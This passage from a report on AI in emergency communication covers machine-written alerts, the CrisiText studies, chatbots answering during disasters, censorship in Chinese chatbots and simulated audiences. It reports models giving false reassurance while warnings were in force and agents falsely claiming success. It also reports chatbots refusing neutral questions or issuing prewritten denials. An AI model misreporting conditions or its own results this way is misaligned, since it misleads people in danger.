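| "Monitor EAS" | Another acronym, for the broadcast alert system | "Local TV and radio" |

The alert does have some good points. It includes two real roads, and its order not to evacuate is clear. A version that keeps these and uses the Lexicon's advice for chemical releases might read:

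> Riverside County Emergency Management: A derailed train is leaking AMMONIA. Breathing it can kill. DANGER AREA: north of Highway 54 and west of I-49. If you are there, GO INSIDE NOW. Close doors and windows. Turn off fans, heating and air conditioning. DO NOT LEAVE until officials say it is safe. For updates, follow local TV and radio.

This is 337 characters long. Any current model could produce something similar, because models are good at removing jargon. Deciding which facts a model may supply is harder.

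A model can reasonably supply general knowledge, such as the danger of breathing ammonia or the need to turn off the air conditioning, though vetted text is a safer source. Officials must supply the facts of this event, including the chemical, the danger area, the time and the agency's full name. The full name in the rewrite is a guess based on the acronym, and somebody at the agency would have to confirm it.

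The decision to keep people indoors must also come from officials. The Lexicon's supplement lists both staying indoors and leaving the area among the actions for a chemical release, because either can be right, depending on factors such as the wind, the size of the leak and how long it will last. A model told only about an ammonia leak could write a well-written evacuation order that sends people into the gas.

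The original alert also lacks information that better wording can't supply. "North of Highway 54 and west of I-49" has no northern or western edge, so somebody 50 miles away could fit the description. Officials choose which area's phones receive the alert, which helps, but people also forward warnings and read them out on the radio. A model should flag the missing boundary so that officials can supply it, and should not add a plausible town. The same applies to a missing shelter address, phone number or time when the danger will end.

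The 90-character limit means leaving out more. "Riverside County: AMMONIA leak. If N of Hwy 54 & W of I-49, GO INSIDE NOW, shut windows." is 88 characters long and barely fits all five elements. But it no longer includes that the gas can kill, that people must not leave or that they should turn off the air conditioning, and it brings back abbreviations. A model can't fit all of this into 90 characters, so officials should use the longer format wherever phones support it.

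### CrisiText

*CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of machine-written warnings. The team created a dataset for training models to write warnings as a crisis unfolds, using descriptions of disasters from FEMA's archive of past alerts and of violent attacks from the Global Terrorism Database. Most of the archived earthquake messages were test alerts, so the team had a model invent the earthquakes.

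They then used GPT-4o mini to turn each description into a chain of up to 15 events and to write a warning of at most 300 characters for each event. The prompt included expert guidelines on tone and FEMA's advice on what to do. This produced about 104,000 messages for nearly 18,000 crises of 13 kinds. For every good message, they generated three deliberately bad ones, with the wrong tone, the wrong advice or both.

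Two crisis communication experts checked 1,000 of the good messages. They found wrong advice in five and made small edits to another 38, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion". This is a good result for a cheap model, but an error rate of one in 200 is still high when the error is telling people to do the wrong thing. If the sample is representative, the full dataset contains roughly 500 messages with bad advice, and a model trained on it could learn to imitate them.

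The team used the dataset to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, and compared its warnings with the good messages. The table shows three scores, all higher when the two texts are more alike. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, BLEU counts shared sequences of words, and BERTScore uses another model to compare meaning.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, examples in the prompt | 0.305 | 0.083 | 0.675 |
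| Training on good and bad messages | 0.394 | 0.144 | 0.740 |
| Training on good messages only | 0.435 | 0.182 | 0.757 |
| Good messages, plus earlier warnings from the same crisis | 0.451 | 0.211 | 0.773 |
| The same, plus FEMA's advice | 0.453 | 0.213 | 0.774 |

Training clearly helped, and so did showing the model the earlier warnings, which kept the style consistent through a crisis. Adding bad examples to the training didn't help by these measures, although a larger model acting as judge rated training with and without them about equally good.

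The scores measure how closely one model's writing resembles another's, because GPT-4o mini wrote the reference messages. Similarity is a poor guide to safety, since "stay indoors" and "do not stay indoors" share most of their words, while a good warning in different words scores badly. Gonella and colleagues acknowledge that they did little analysis of factual accuracy or of the harm a misleading warning could do, and they want such systems to assist experts, not replace them.

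In a more revealing test, the team left one kind of crisis out of the training data and then asked for warnings about it. They scored the description of the threat separately from the advice. Without FEMA's advice in the prompt, the description scored 0.510 on ROUGE-1 and the advice only 0.249. Adding FEMA's text barely changed the description score and raised the advice score to 0.269. That gain was small, but the judge model rated the instructions written with FEMA's text better in 74 per cent of comparisons for attacks, 71 per cent for winter weather and 63 per cent for tornadoes. A model therefore needs an official source for its advice about a new danger, though it can describe the danger from the incident report.

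The team also tested models as editors of bad warnings. The trained editor made messages with both faults more like the good versions, raising their ROUGE-1 score from 0.266 to 0.380. When messages had only one fault, the same model without training made them less like the good versions. For messages with the wrong advice, the score fell from 0.359 to 0.292. Asking an untrained small model to improve a warning could therefore easily make it worse.

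CrisiText and the Lexicon differ on tone. The CrisiText prompt tells the model to avoid alarming terms in order to prevent panic, whereas the Lexicon's text for a chemical release mentions "possibly death" and its templates put key actions in capitals. An ammonia warning that avoids mentioning death may lead people to delay protecting themselves. The Lexicon's approach seems better for hazards that can kill within minutes, while a calmer tone makes more sense for a heatwave that builds over several days.

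### Writing in several languages

Many of the people an alert reaches may not read its language. In *CrisiLangs*, Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) extended the work from English to Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian. They had one native speaker per language translate and adapt the 1,000 messages that the experts had checked, and replaced the American emergency number, 911, with Europe's 112. They then trained a single Llama-3.1-8B model on all five languages.

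The model writes each warning directly in the target language, rather than in English for machine translation. Gonella, Menini and Guerini cite a 2026 test by Ticona and Anastasopoulos of machine translation on crisis texts in 30 languages, in which quality dropped substantially for languages with little training data and for translation out of English.

Direct generation still relies on some machine translation, because the event descriptions and safety guidelines that go into the model are machine-translated. The team considers errors there less critical, since the public never sees that text. This is only partly convincing. If the translation confuses "above the dam" with "below the dam", the model will repeat the mistake in natural Greek, where it will be harder to notice than in a clumsy translation. The team also didn't compare its method with translating a finished English warning,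 so it is unclear whether direct generation is better.

Training improved the scores in every language. Across all five languages, at the lowest temperature setting, ROUGE-L (which rewards shared words in the same order) rose from 0.211 to 0.331, and BERTScore rose from 0.892 to 0.916. The untrained model's messages averaged 173 characters, which is often too short for useful advice. The trained model's messages averaged 295 characters, close to the human average of 304.

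Native speakers with expertise in crisis communication then compared warnings generated at three temperatures, each judging warnings for 50 events in their own language. The lowest temperature, 0.2, which gives the least random wording, got the most votes in every language, from 24 of 49 in German to 37 of 50 in Greek. This makes sense because warnings have little need for original phrasing.

The Bulgarian results are the most important. When the prompt included the safety guidelines, the Bulgarian judge rejected all three candidate messages for 13 of the 50 events because of errors in the text. Without the guidelines, the judge could choose a message for every event. The automatic scores did not reflect this difference. At the lowest temperature, ROUGE-L was 0.283 with the guidelines and 0.281 without them. An agency that relied on the scores could have put the faulty version into service.

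Standard tools can fail even more badly. The usual software for computing ROUGE keeps only Latin letters and digits, so it would have discarded about 98 per cent of the Bulgarian words and 95 per cent of the Greek. The team noticed and replaced that part of the software, but a less careful team might have scored little more than the numbers and foreign names.

A stronger model would probably make far fewer of these errors. Both studies trained only Llama-3.1-8B, and the leading models of late 2026 are much better at grammar in languages such as Bulgarian. It's still unclear how well they would do in smaller languages, and someone who knows the language still needs to check the warnings.

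Length is another difficulty. The human-written Greek messages averaged 331 characters and the English ones 269. If the Greek version of the ammonia alert were longer by the same proportion, it would be about 415 characters and no longer fit. A model could write a shorter Greek version, but somebody would have to decide which advice to drop.

American regulators have chosen templates instead. From June 2028, phone companies that carry the alerts must support templates in the 13 most common US languages, according to APCO International's *FCC Advances New Enhancements for Wireless Emergency Alerts*. The FCC, which regulates US telecommunications, requires phones to store ready-made text and display it in the owner's chosen language. Officials can fill in only the agency, place, time and a web link, according to the Federal Register (2025). Translators prepare the sentences in advance, which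 prevents grammatical errors during an emergency, but officials can't add details such as the closure of a particular bridge. Templates look like the safer choice for common hazards. Generated text could supply details that no template covers, provided someone who reads the language can check it.

### The Isaias graphic

In October 2026, Hurricane Isaias hit the US Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. An emergency manager in an Alabama county used an AI chatbot to make a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast, and published it even though it was wrong. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) attributes the account to Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama and heard about the graphic from a meteorologist. "It did what he wanted it to do, but it was not meteorologically accurate," she told Bittle.

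The account is second-hand and names neither the manager nor the county, so it can't show how often this happens or whether anyone was harmed. It does show how an honest official can go wrong. According to Myers, the manager was trying to get people to focus on the risk in his county. The chatbot gave him the persuasive picture he had asked for, but it included a specific scientific claim that he apparently couldn't check. A specialist would have been suspicious at once, because meteorologists mostly use "sting jet" for a narrow stream of violent wind in certain storms outside the tropics.

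A graphic is also harder to check than a sentence. If a text warns of 100-mile-an-hour winds in Mobile, a colleague can look up the forecast. Checking a shaded area on a map can mean comparing hundreds of streets with the official map, and few people will compare them all. It is safer to use ordinary software to draw the map from the weather service's data, and to use the model only to help with the caption.

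Most emergency agencies don't allow their staff to use generative AI, Bittle reports, but Myers and most other experts he cites think that many staff use it anyway. A ban may make matters worse if it leads staff to use a chatbot privately and skip the review they would otherwise have asked for. How the public judges AI-written messages depends partly on whether people know that AI wrote them.

### Checking the draft

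The usual answer to all these problems is to have a responsible person review each message before release, and some rules require this. How much the review helps depends on what the reviewer knows and how much time they have.

Any reviewer can spot an unexplained acronym or a missing place in a draft. With the incident log open, a reviewer can also catch a wrong road or time. Bad advice is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to know the hazard to see that a sensible-sounding instruction is wrong for ammonia. A reviewer who doesn't read Bulgarian can catch almost nothing in a Bulgarian warning. If the log itself contains the wrong road, checking the draft against it won't reveal the error.

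Software can do some of this work, such as counting characters or comparing road names with the log. It is much less reliable at judging what a text implies. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested an automated text check on chatbot answers about storms. The check missed 53 of the 57 answers that a human rater had labelled falsely reassuring.

Human reviewers have a different weakness, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to stop looking for problems it hasn't flagged. Psychologists have studied it most in fields such as aviation and medicine. Few studies have measured it directly in emergency warnings, so the size of the effect there is uncertain, but the conditions encourage it because the draft is well written, the reviewer is in a hurry, and nearly every earlier draft was fine.

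The CrisiText figures suggest that a reviewer would rarely come across a serious mistake. If one message in 200 gave wrong advice, a county that sends 50 alerts a year would get one about every four years. By then the reviewer may have approved 199 sound drafts and be used to clicking "send". The two experts who found the five bad messages were looking for faults in a dataset, without the pressure of an emergency, so reviewers probably can't do much better than they did.

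The reviewer would do better to write down the place, time and protective action from the log before reading the draft, and then compare them. This takes perhaps a minute and prevents the draft from shaping what the reviewer expects to see. Software could also highlight every fact in the draft and show the log entry it came from, so that a shelter address with no entry would stand out. Fixed wording from the Lexicon also helps, because experts have already checked it and the reviewer can concentrate on the filled-in details.

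All of this takes time, which is what the model was supposed to save. Suppose that an official needs *W* minutes to write a warning by hand, that getting a draft from the model takes *D* minutes and reviewing it takes *R*, and that the reviewer rejects a share *p* of drafts and writes those warnings from scratch. The average time with the model is then

*D* + *R* + *pW*

and the model saves time only if this is less than *W*.

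If an official takes 12 minutes to write a warning, while a model takes one minute to draft it and a reviewer takes five to check it, the model halves the time to six minutes, provided every draft is usable. These figures are invented but plausible. If the reviewer rejects 26 per cent of drafts, as the Bulgarian judge did with the guidelines version, and an official writes those warnings by hand, the average rises to about nine minutes. If a careful review also takes nine minutes instead of five, the average becomes 13 minutes, and the agency is slower with the model than without it. An official under pressure can recover the time by reviewing less carefully, and nobody will notice until the model produces a bad draft.

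The average also does not show the worst case, in which staff reject the draft and the warning in this example takes 18 minutes, six more than writing by hand. Those six minutes matter a great deal in an ammonia leak. Rejection is most likely when the hazard is unusual or the model is weak in the language needed. Agencies can avoid much of the risk by preparing and checking messages in advance for the hazards they expect. A model's drafts are also most useful then, because there is time to read them properly. Few agencies had prepared messages this way when the Lexicon appeared. Of more than 1,200 people who had joined FEMA's webinars on warning messages since 2020, only about 10 per cent reported having 90-character messages ready.

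## What do chatbots tell people who ask them during an emergency?

After a flood warning, people may want to know whether their street is included, whether the bridge is still open or what to do with a horse. Many now ask a chatbot, and the answer depends mostly on whether the chatbot has access to current official information. Without it, the chatbot may well describe dangerous conditions as calm.

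### Official chatbots and commercial assistants

Some people ask a public body's chatbot, while others ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini. A public body chooses its own chatbot's sources, can correct it, and is accountable for its mistakes. It has little influence over the commercial assistants that many people already use. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 54 per cent of American adults under 30 use chatbots to search for information, compared with 20 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The survey didn't cover emergencies, but people in a hurry probably use the tool they know.

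Aid organisations and health agencies have run chatbots for years. The US public health agency had one during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2024 the Red Cross used one called Clara to tell people about shelters and financial help during Hurricanes Helene and Milton. The political scientist Joseph Uscinski, in Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster*, doubts that people in the middle of a disaster have time for chatbots.

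The best-documented recent example is Ask CAL FIRE, which California's fire agency launched in May 2025. The Office of the Governor of California promised "near-real-time emergency information" in *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). About a month later, the news site CalMatters asked the chatbot whether the Ranch Fire, which had burned more than 4,000 acres, was contained. The chatbot gave a six-day-old figure of 50 per cent, but the fire was by then 85 per cent contained. The error made the fire sound worse than it was, but with a growing fire the same delay would have understated the danger.

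The chatbot also couldn't tell people about evacuation orders, though it correctly listed the active fires. When CalMatters asked what to put in an "evacuation kit", it listed the items, but when asked about a "go bag" or a "wildfire ready kit", it gave a link or said it wasn't sure.

A team of about four people had tested Cal Fire's chatbot before launch, using questions they expected from the public. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies government use of AI, told CalMatters that an agency should set performance criteria before it chooses a supplier, and that an independent body should ideally write them. Mila Gascó-Hernandez of the University at Albany would also have members of the public try the system first, because they will word their questions in ways that staff don't expect. Cal Fire said it was improving the answers by reviewing people's questions, so the chatbot may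 be better now.

A newer prototype, CrisisChat from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, helps people find shelters. It uses flood predictions and estimates of where everyone else will go to avoid sending a whole district to the same shelter. This could save lives, but it may send some people past the nearest shelter for the benefit of others. The chatbot should explain why, since people who know of a closer shelter may otherwise ignore the advice.

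### How live data reaches the answer

Since a model's training ends long before an emergency begins, other software has to fetch the current warning for it. Stormwise, an open-source severe-weather assistant that Fadurudeen built, does this in four steps:

1. It converts the name of the user's town into map coordinates.
2. It requests the current weather there from one service and the active alerts from the US National Weather Service.
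3. It gives the model each alert's headline, type, severity, urgency and area, along with instructions on how to answer.
4. The model returns the main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme", a list of things to do and its reasoning.

Stormwise leaves out the full text of the alert and the official advice on what to do, so the model has to supply the advice from its general knowledge. CrisiText's results suggest that an official source matters most for such advice.

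Each step can fail. If the alert service doesn't respond and the software passes on an empty list, the model can't distinguish a failed connection from a day with no alerts. Stormwise avoids a similar problem with places outside the United States by marking them as unsupported. Late data is harder to detect, because an old containment figure looks like a new one unless it has a timestamp.

An alert can also be a test. The weather service sends test warnings through the same feed as real ones and marks their status as "Test", but Stormwise didn't check this field. An early version of Fadurudeen's dataset contained ten tsunami warnings, all of them tests. He noticed only because the model's answer identified one as a test.

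Stormwise also limited the model's answers to 500 tokens. In three of the 69 cases with an active alert, the full system returned no guidance. When Fadurudeen ran those cases again, the system gave guidance but used nearly all 500 tokens, so he suspects that the original answers had been cut off. People facing several dangers need longer answers, so a tight limit is most likely to fail them.

### The false reassurance study

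Chatbots can give false reassurance by suggesting that conditions are calm while an official warning is in force. Fadurudeen found this while testing Stormwise in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning. A version without access to alerts said there were none, although the weather service had issued two.

To find out how common this was, he recorded real alerts and weather over four days in October 2026 and turned them into 117 cases that he could replay. An alert was active in 69 cases, there was none in 32, and 16 were outside the United States. He ran every case through five versions of the assistant, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and read all 342 answers to the alert cases himself.

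The table shows how often each version gave false reassurance, and how often it raised an alarm in the 32 US cases with no alert. "Any alarm" means a severity other than "none".

| Version | False reassurance | Any alarm on a quiet day | Moderate or worse alarm on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, with alerts | 0 of 66 | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 96.9% | 46.9% |
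| No alerts, told to disclose this | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 100% | 46.9% |
| Bare question, no instructions | 0 of 69 | Not measured | Not measured |

When asked only how to prepare in a given place, the model always asked what the user was preparing for and gave no guidance, so the result in the last row is not a success.

With the same neutral prompt, the model gave false reassurance in 26 cases without the alerts and in none with them. In those 26 cases, it described unremarkable conditions or said there was no immediate threat. Unlike in Tucson, it never denied outright that an alert existed, but these answers could be just as effective at keeping somebody at home.

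Telling the model to admit that it couldn't see live alerts, and to refer people to official sources, didn't help. It made the admission in only 12 of 69 answers. False reassurance was slightly more common than without the instruction, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Fadurudeen counted answers that both admitted this limitation and reassured the user as admissions, so the figure of 31 for false reassurance may be an underestimate.

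This result was unexpected. Fadurudeen cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which a similar instruction cut false claims of success by AI agents from 22.8 to 9.3 per cent. The agents' tools had failed in that experiment, whereas his model never received the alerts. He has no firm explanation for why the results differed, though. Developers shouldn't assume that a disclaimer makes up for missing data.

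The model also raised alarm on quiet days. Given a neutral prompt and no active alerts to report, it did so in 28 of 32 cases. Nearly all of these alarms were only "minor", so the harm from any one answer is small. Without access to alerts, the model raised a moderate alarm on almost half the quiet days. Because it also understated the danger on many dangerous days, its answers were a poor guide to whether a day was safe.

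People could learn to ignore an assistant that often gives false alarms, though the evidence for this "cry wolf" effect is mixed. A survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, which Fadurudeen cites, suggests that fears of the effect may be exaggerated.

The full system's prompt included a sentence telling the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. Adding that sentence to the neutral prompt cut the alarms on quiet days from 28 of 32 to 10 of 32. Removing it from the full prompt raised the number only from zero to one, so something else in that prompt was also preventing most of these alarms.

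The study has serious limits. Fadurudeen was the only rater, and he had built the system he was judging. Using a yes-or-no rating, he first marked six of the full system's 66 answers as false reassurance. He then wrote a more detailed scheme with seven categories, and the count fell to zero. He argues that the six answers had named the real danger, even if some played it down. The distinction is reasonable, but it is uncomfortable that he drew it after seeing the result.

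The alerts still make a large difference under a stricter count, but the full system no longer looks perfect. If answers that played down the alert or discussed the wrong hazard also count as failures, the full system failed in 7 of 66 cases (11 per cent), and the version with no alerts and a neutral prompt failed in 52 of 69 (75 per cent).

Zero failures in 66 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5.5 per cent. At that upper limit, if 10,000 people asked during a storm, about 550 would get false reassurance. The cases came from a few days in late October and included almost no tornadoes, hurricanes, heatwaves or wildfires, and no alerts in the most severe category. The recording computer was in sleep mode for 77 per cent of the period, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings. Fadurudeen also didn't assess whether the safety advice was correct.

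Fadurudeen tested one model inside one system, and many commercial assistants can search the web, so the 37.7 per cent figure is not an error rate for those assistants. His version without alerts is most like an assistant whose search is switched off, fails or finds an old page. A stronger model might answer more cautiously when it lacks information, but it couldn't report a warning it had never received.

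### Tone and credibility

People also have to believe an answer before they will act on it. *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 441 Florida residents talked to a GPT-4 chatbot about an imaginary hurricane that was weeks away. Roughly equal numbers of the participants were Black, Hispanic and white.

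The team tested a formal chatbot and a casual one that used slang and emojis. For about half of the Black and Hispanic participants, the chatbot also adapted to their ethnicity. It used a culturally familiar name, suggested culturally relevant items for an emergency kit, and offered Hispanic participants a choice of languages. After a pilot with 40 people, the team adjusted the prompts to favour giving information over promising actions such as dialling 911.

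The formal chatbot seemed about one point less friendly on a seven-point scale. Its formality directly raised its credibility by 0.58 points, but people also found a chatbot 0.45 points more credible for each point of friendliness, so the net gain from a formal tone was only about 0.13 points. Zhao and colleagues advise agencies to use a mainly formal tone, but by this calculation the choice makes little difference to credibility.

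Cultural tailoring had an even smaller effect on credibility, but Black and Hispanic participants rated the tailored chatbot's information somewhat more relevant to their community (3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.38 for the generic chatbot). Offering people their own language is worthwhile for practical reasons, regardless of its effect on credibility.

People who found the chatbot more credible also felt better prepared and were more willing to look for official information and share what they had learned. The experiment measured these feelings and intentions but did not test whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Credibility is only useful if they are, and a chatbot without access to the current warning is more dangerous if people trust it.

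### Chinese chatbots and unrest

In China, companies also withhold answers deliberately. In August 2025, residents of Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, protested against the official response to a teenage bullying case that had been filmed and posted online. Police beat some of the protesters. China Media Project asked several chatbots about these events on the companies' own websites.

| Chatbot | Response |
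|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu) | Refused to discuss "Jiangyou police" |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | Refused to discuss "Jiangyou police" |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Began an answer about the protests, which then disappeared |
| Ernie-4.5 (Baidu) | Gave what looked like a prewritten denial that police had beaten people |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Described the bullying, but advised changing the subject |

Chinese rules help explain how companies can react so fast. To register a model for public use, a company must submit at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and then update the list at least once a week. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied five services in March 2025 and found that companies blocked some questions on arrival, some during the web search and some after the model had begun to answer. The last kind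 of blocking fits the disappearing text in DeepSeek's case.

These filters are separate from the model, so a copy that someone downloads and runs on their own computer doesn't have them. But that copy isn't much use in an emergency without an internet connection.

Colville and colleagues mostly used such copies, so the official positions they found in all ten companies' models come mainly from training. For example, when asked how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, DeepSeek gave no figure and described the government's "swift" response.

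The same study reports that three leading chatbots, Doubao, Ernie and Qwen, can no longer answer questions about developing situations such as protests. The Jiangyou tests suggest that the blocking is incomplete. Doubao gave a partial answer, and Ernie and Kimi-K2 gave some information when the researchers replaced "Jiangyou" with the Chinese for "soy sauce", which sounds almost the same. Kimi-K2 also described in detail how a driver had hit a crowd outside a primary school in Zhejiang, using articles that had since disappeared from WeChat.

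None of these questions asked for safety advice, and the tests give no reason to think that Chinese companies block advice about floods or earthquakes. But a question about safety can contain the same words as a question about politics. A parent in Jiangyou might have wanted to know which streets to avoid on the way home from school. Two chatbots refused to discuss even the neutral phrase "Jiangyou police", so somebody looking for the police station's phone number might have got the same refusal.

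A plain refusal is usually less dangerous than false reassurance, because the person knows to look elsewhere. In Jiangyou there were few other places to look, since platforms were deleting videos and Weibo was blocking searches. People in that position will probably rely on rumours, which is what the authorities say they want to prevent. Ernie's denial was worse than a refusal. The chatbot called the claim of police violence inaccurate "because police are law enforcement officers who maintain social order", which doesn't help someone decide whether it is safe to walk past the police.

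Any chatbot that can't or won't answer could still help by giving the emergency number and telling people where to find official warnings. This would be easy to add to a prewritten refusal.

### Getting official information into assistants

Agencies can't control what commercial assistants tell people, but they can make official information easier to find and harder to misread. Government Communications, the UK government's communications profession, has a policy of letting AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, read its campaign websites. The policy was last updated in August 2025. Websites list which pages crawlers may read in a file called robots.txt, and some use it to turn AI crawlers away. If an official site does this, an assistant may have to rely on newspapers, forums or speculation.

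Allowing crawlers is sensible but of limited help. A page copied at noon won't contain an evacuation order issued at three o'clock, and an assistant that has the right page may still use a wrong one. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots repeated false claims circulating online, in some cases after the charity had published articles about them. The UK policy also covers campaign sites, which are better suited to general advice than to urgent warnings.

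A live feed is much better for warnings. The US weather service lets any developer request the active alerts for a given point, with the severity, area and status in separate fields that software can read. Other agencies could do the same for road closures and shelters. Every entry should include issue and expiry times so that an assistant can discard it once it expires. The feed should also indicate when there are no alerts, because an empty page could mean that the server has failed.

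Different agencies are often responsible for different parts of the information. In California, law enforcement issues evacuation orders, while Cal Fire reports on the fires. Residents want both in one answer, so the agencies need a shared feed or at least links between their pages. They should also use the public's words, such as "go bag", alongside their own.

Developers then have to use the data properly. An assistant should say when it last checked for alerts, distinguish "there are no alerts for your area" from "I couldn't check", and pass on the official instructions as well as the headline.

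However, assistants need independent reporting as well as official data to answer questions about how officials are behaving. A weather service has the instruments to measure a storm and little reason to lie about it, but a police force has strong reason to play down its own violence. In Jiangyou, an assistant that relied only on official sources would have repeated the authorities' version of events.

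Agencies can test this by asking the main assistants the questions residents are likely to ask, in several wordings, and comparing the answers with the warnings in force. Querying the models for Fadurudeen's whole study cost about seven dollars. Somebody would still have to read the answers, since his automated check missed nearly all the false reassurance, but even a small county could test a few dozen questions before the next storm.

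## Can models help officials test messages and persuade people?

Before issuing a warning, officials can have a model play members of the public and react to the draft. Afterwards, they can have a model talk to people who are still unconvinced. Models seem good at finding possible problems in a draft but poor at predicting how different groups will react. In conversation, they can change people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do, but there is much less evidence on whether they can get people to leave a street that is about to flood.

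### Echo and the stay-at-home poster

A UK government poster from January 2021 told people to stay at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. It showed women home-schooling, cleaning and caring for children, while the only man relaxed on a sofa. The public took it as a message about who does the housework, and the government withdrew it within days.

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, gives the poster as an example of the mistakes that its app Echo is meant to catch. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, an article from September 2026, describes how officials use it:

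1. An officer pastes in a draft announcement, along with any pictures.
2. Echo shows it to several personas, which are characters played by a model. Each represents a type of Singaporean.
3. The personas respond, drawing on transcripts of real focus groups, so their objections should trace back to opinions that actual Singaporeans have expressed.
4. The officer rewrites the draft, raises the problem with colleagues or takes it to a focus group of real people.

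The team tried Echo on a sample budget announcement about a S$2 billion scheme to help employers raise low wages over three years. A small-business owner persona complained about cost, red tape and staffing. A "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change after the three years. Better wording might answer the business owner's complaints, but the intellectual's question is about the policy itself.

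GovTech says the personas produce "hypotheses, not conclusions", and that the aim is better focus groups, not fewer. A colleague from another department might also have noticed the man on the sofa, so a fair test would compare the personas with a quick look by an outsider as well as with no check at all.

Echo's main attraction in an emergency is its speed, because a focus group can take months to organise and analyse. But a persona can only draw on what its focus group discussed. Transcripts about wages are little help in predicting how people would interpret an order to stay indoors during a chemical leak. An agency that wanted a version of Echo for warnings would first have to interview people who had received warnings, including those who ignored them.

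### How well simulated audiences match real ones

A simulated audience is a set of characters played by a model and used to predict how real people would react. In most tests, researchers give the model a description of a person, ask it to answer a survey question as that person, and compare its answers with those of real people.

*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found simulated samples can match human averages but vary too little. Models have also predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. This is encouraging for officials, because choosing between two drafts of a message is a similar task.

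Models are much worse at predicting the answers of individuals and groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models' answers with real people's answers to 10 questions from a US social survey and 16 from a survey of values in 63 countries. They built a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics, such as age, sex and education. On the US questions, the models at best matched the table's accuracy. On the international questions, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best simple method.

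The models also stereotyped people. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) suggests that a model relies on a few cues in the description it is given and applies them far more consistently than real people do. If the description is of a retired conservative, the model gives the answer one would expect, though many retired conservatives would answer differently.

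This could send help to the wrong people. Chen and colleagues found that the models exaggerated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four, and would have directed a team to the wrong group in 50 to 72 per cent of cases. If 60 per cent of a town's older residents and 50 per cent of its younger ones would leave when told to, a model that tripled this gap might estimate 70 and 40 per cent. Officials would then concentrate on the younger residents, even though both groups needed persuading.

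Chen and colleagues found that larger models did no better. The four models they tested are no longer among the strongest, but the result suggests that greater capability alone may not fix the problem. They tested only personas built from a list of characteristics, and personas built from richer material, such as Echo's transcripts, might do better. The choice of model also matters. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) found that one model's answers leaned towards agreement, while another's tended to be too low.

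The evidence is better for using models to find objections than to count them. *Augur* (2026) describes a system that simulates how people will react to changes in products and policies. In 16 past cases, it predicted between 67 and 90 per cent of the concerns that real people had raised, depending on which of four models judged the results. This measure doesn't penalise false alarms, though. A simulation that listed 40 concerns, including 8 of the 10 real ones, would score 80 per cent, and an official would still have to work out which 8 were real.

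A new crisis is probably the hardest case to simulate. Work reviewed in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests whether a simulation that matches one survey also matches new populations, times and settings. On the first evening of a flood, all three may be new, and officials have no real answers to check the simulation against. The model also lacks local information, such as whether the pumps failed last spring or the last evacuation was a false alarm, unless somebody supplies it. Residents may be frightened, short of sleep and watching what their neighbours do, while the surveys used to test models mostly record people answering calmly.

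It therefore makes sense for agencies to do most of their testing in advance, with real people, on the messages they expect to need. During the emergency itself, officials could still use a simulated audience to look for ways people might misread a draft, but they shouldn't use it to predict what share of the town will comply.

### Rehearsing on a simulated social network

Some researchers simulate a whole social network, so that simulated users react to each other as well as to the government. *POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at a university in Zhengzhou using data from three real controversies on Weibo, and presents it as a way to test strategies for guiding public opinion.

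POSIM's characters are ordinary users, opinion leaders, media accounts and government accounts. When a character becomes active, a language model updates its beliefs, gives it a motive and chooses an action, such as a post or a repost. Each character also has six emotions, scored from 0 to 1, which fade with time and spread between neighbours according to a simple rule:

new emotion = (1 − *ρ*) × own emotion + *ρ* × neighbours' average

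If *ρ* is 0.25, a calm user with an anger score of 0.2 whose neighbours average 0.6 moves to 0.3.

The timing comes from a Hawkes process, a mathematical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Here an official announcement can set off posts, and each post can set off more. In the simplest version, if each post triggers *n* others on average and *n* is less than 1, one original post leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *n*) posts. The total is 5 when *n* is 0.8 and 10 when *n* is 0.9, so a small error in estimating how readily people respond can double the predicted size of a controversy.

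The software compares strategies by saving the state of the network at one moment and running it forward several times, with a different official response each time. Zhang and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, sympathetic official messages deepened negative feeling instead of easing it, which they call an "empathy paradox".

This might be true of real people, who can find official sympathy irritating when they want their water back, but the simulation can't establish it. Researchers can use real Weibo data to check whether POSIM reproduces what happened after the response officials actually gave. But a rehearsal is supposed to predict what would happen after a different response, and the data can't show that.

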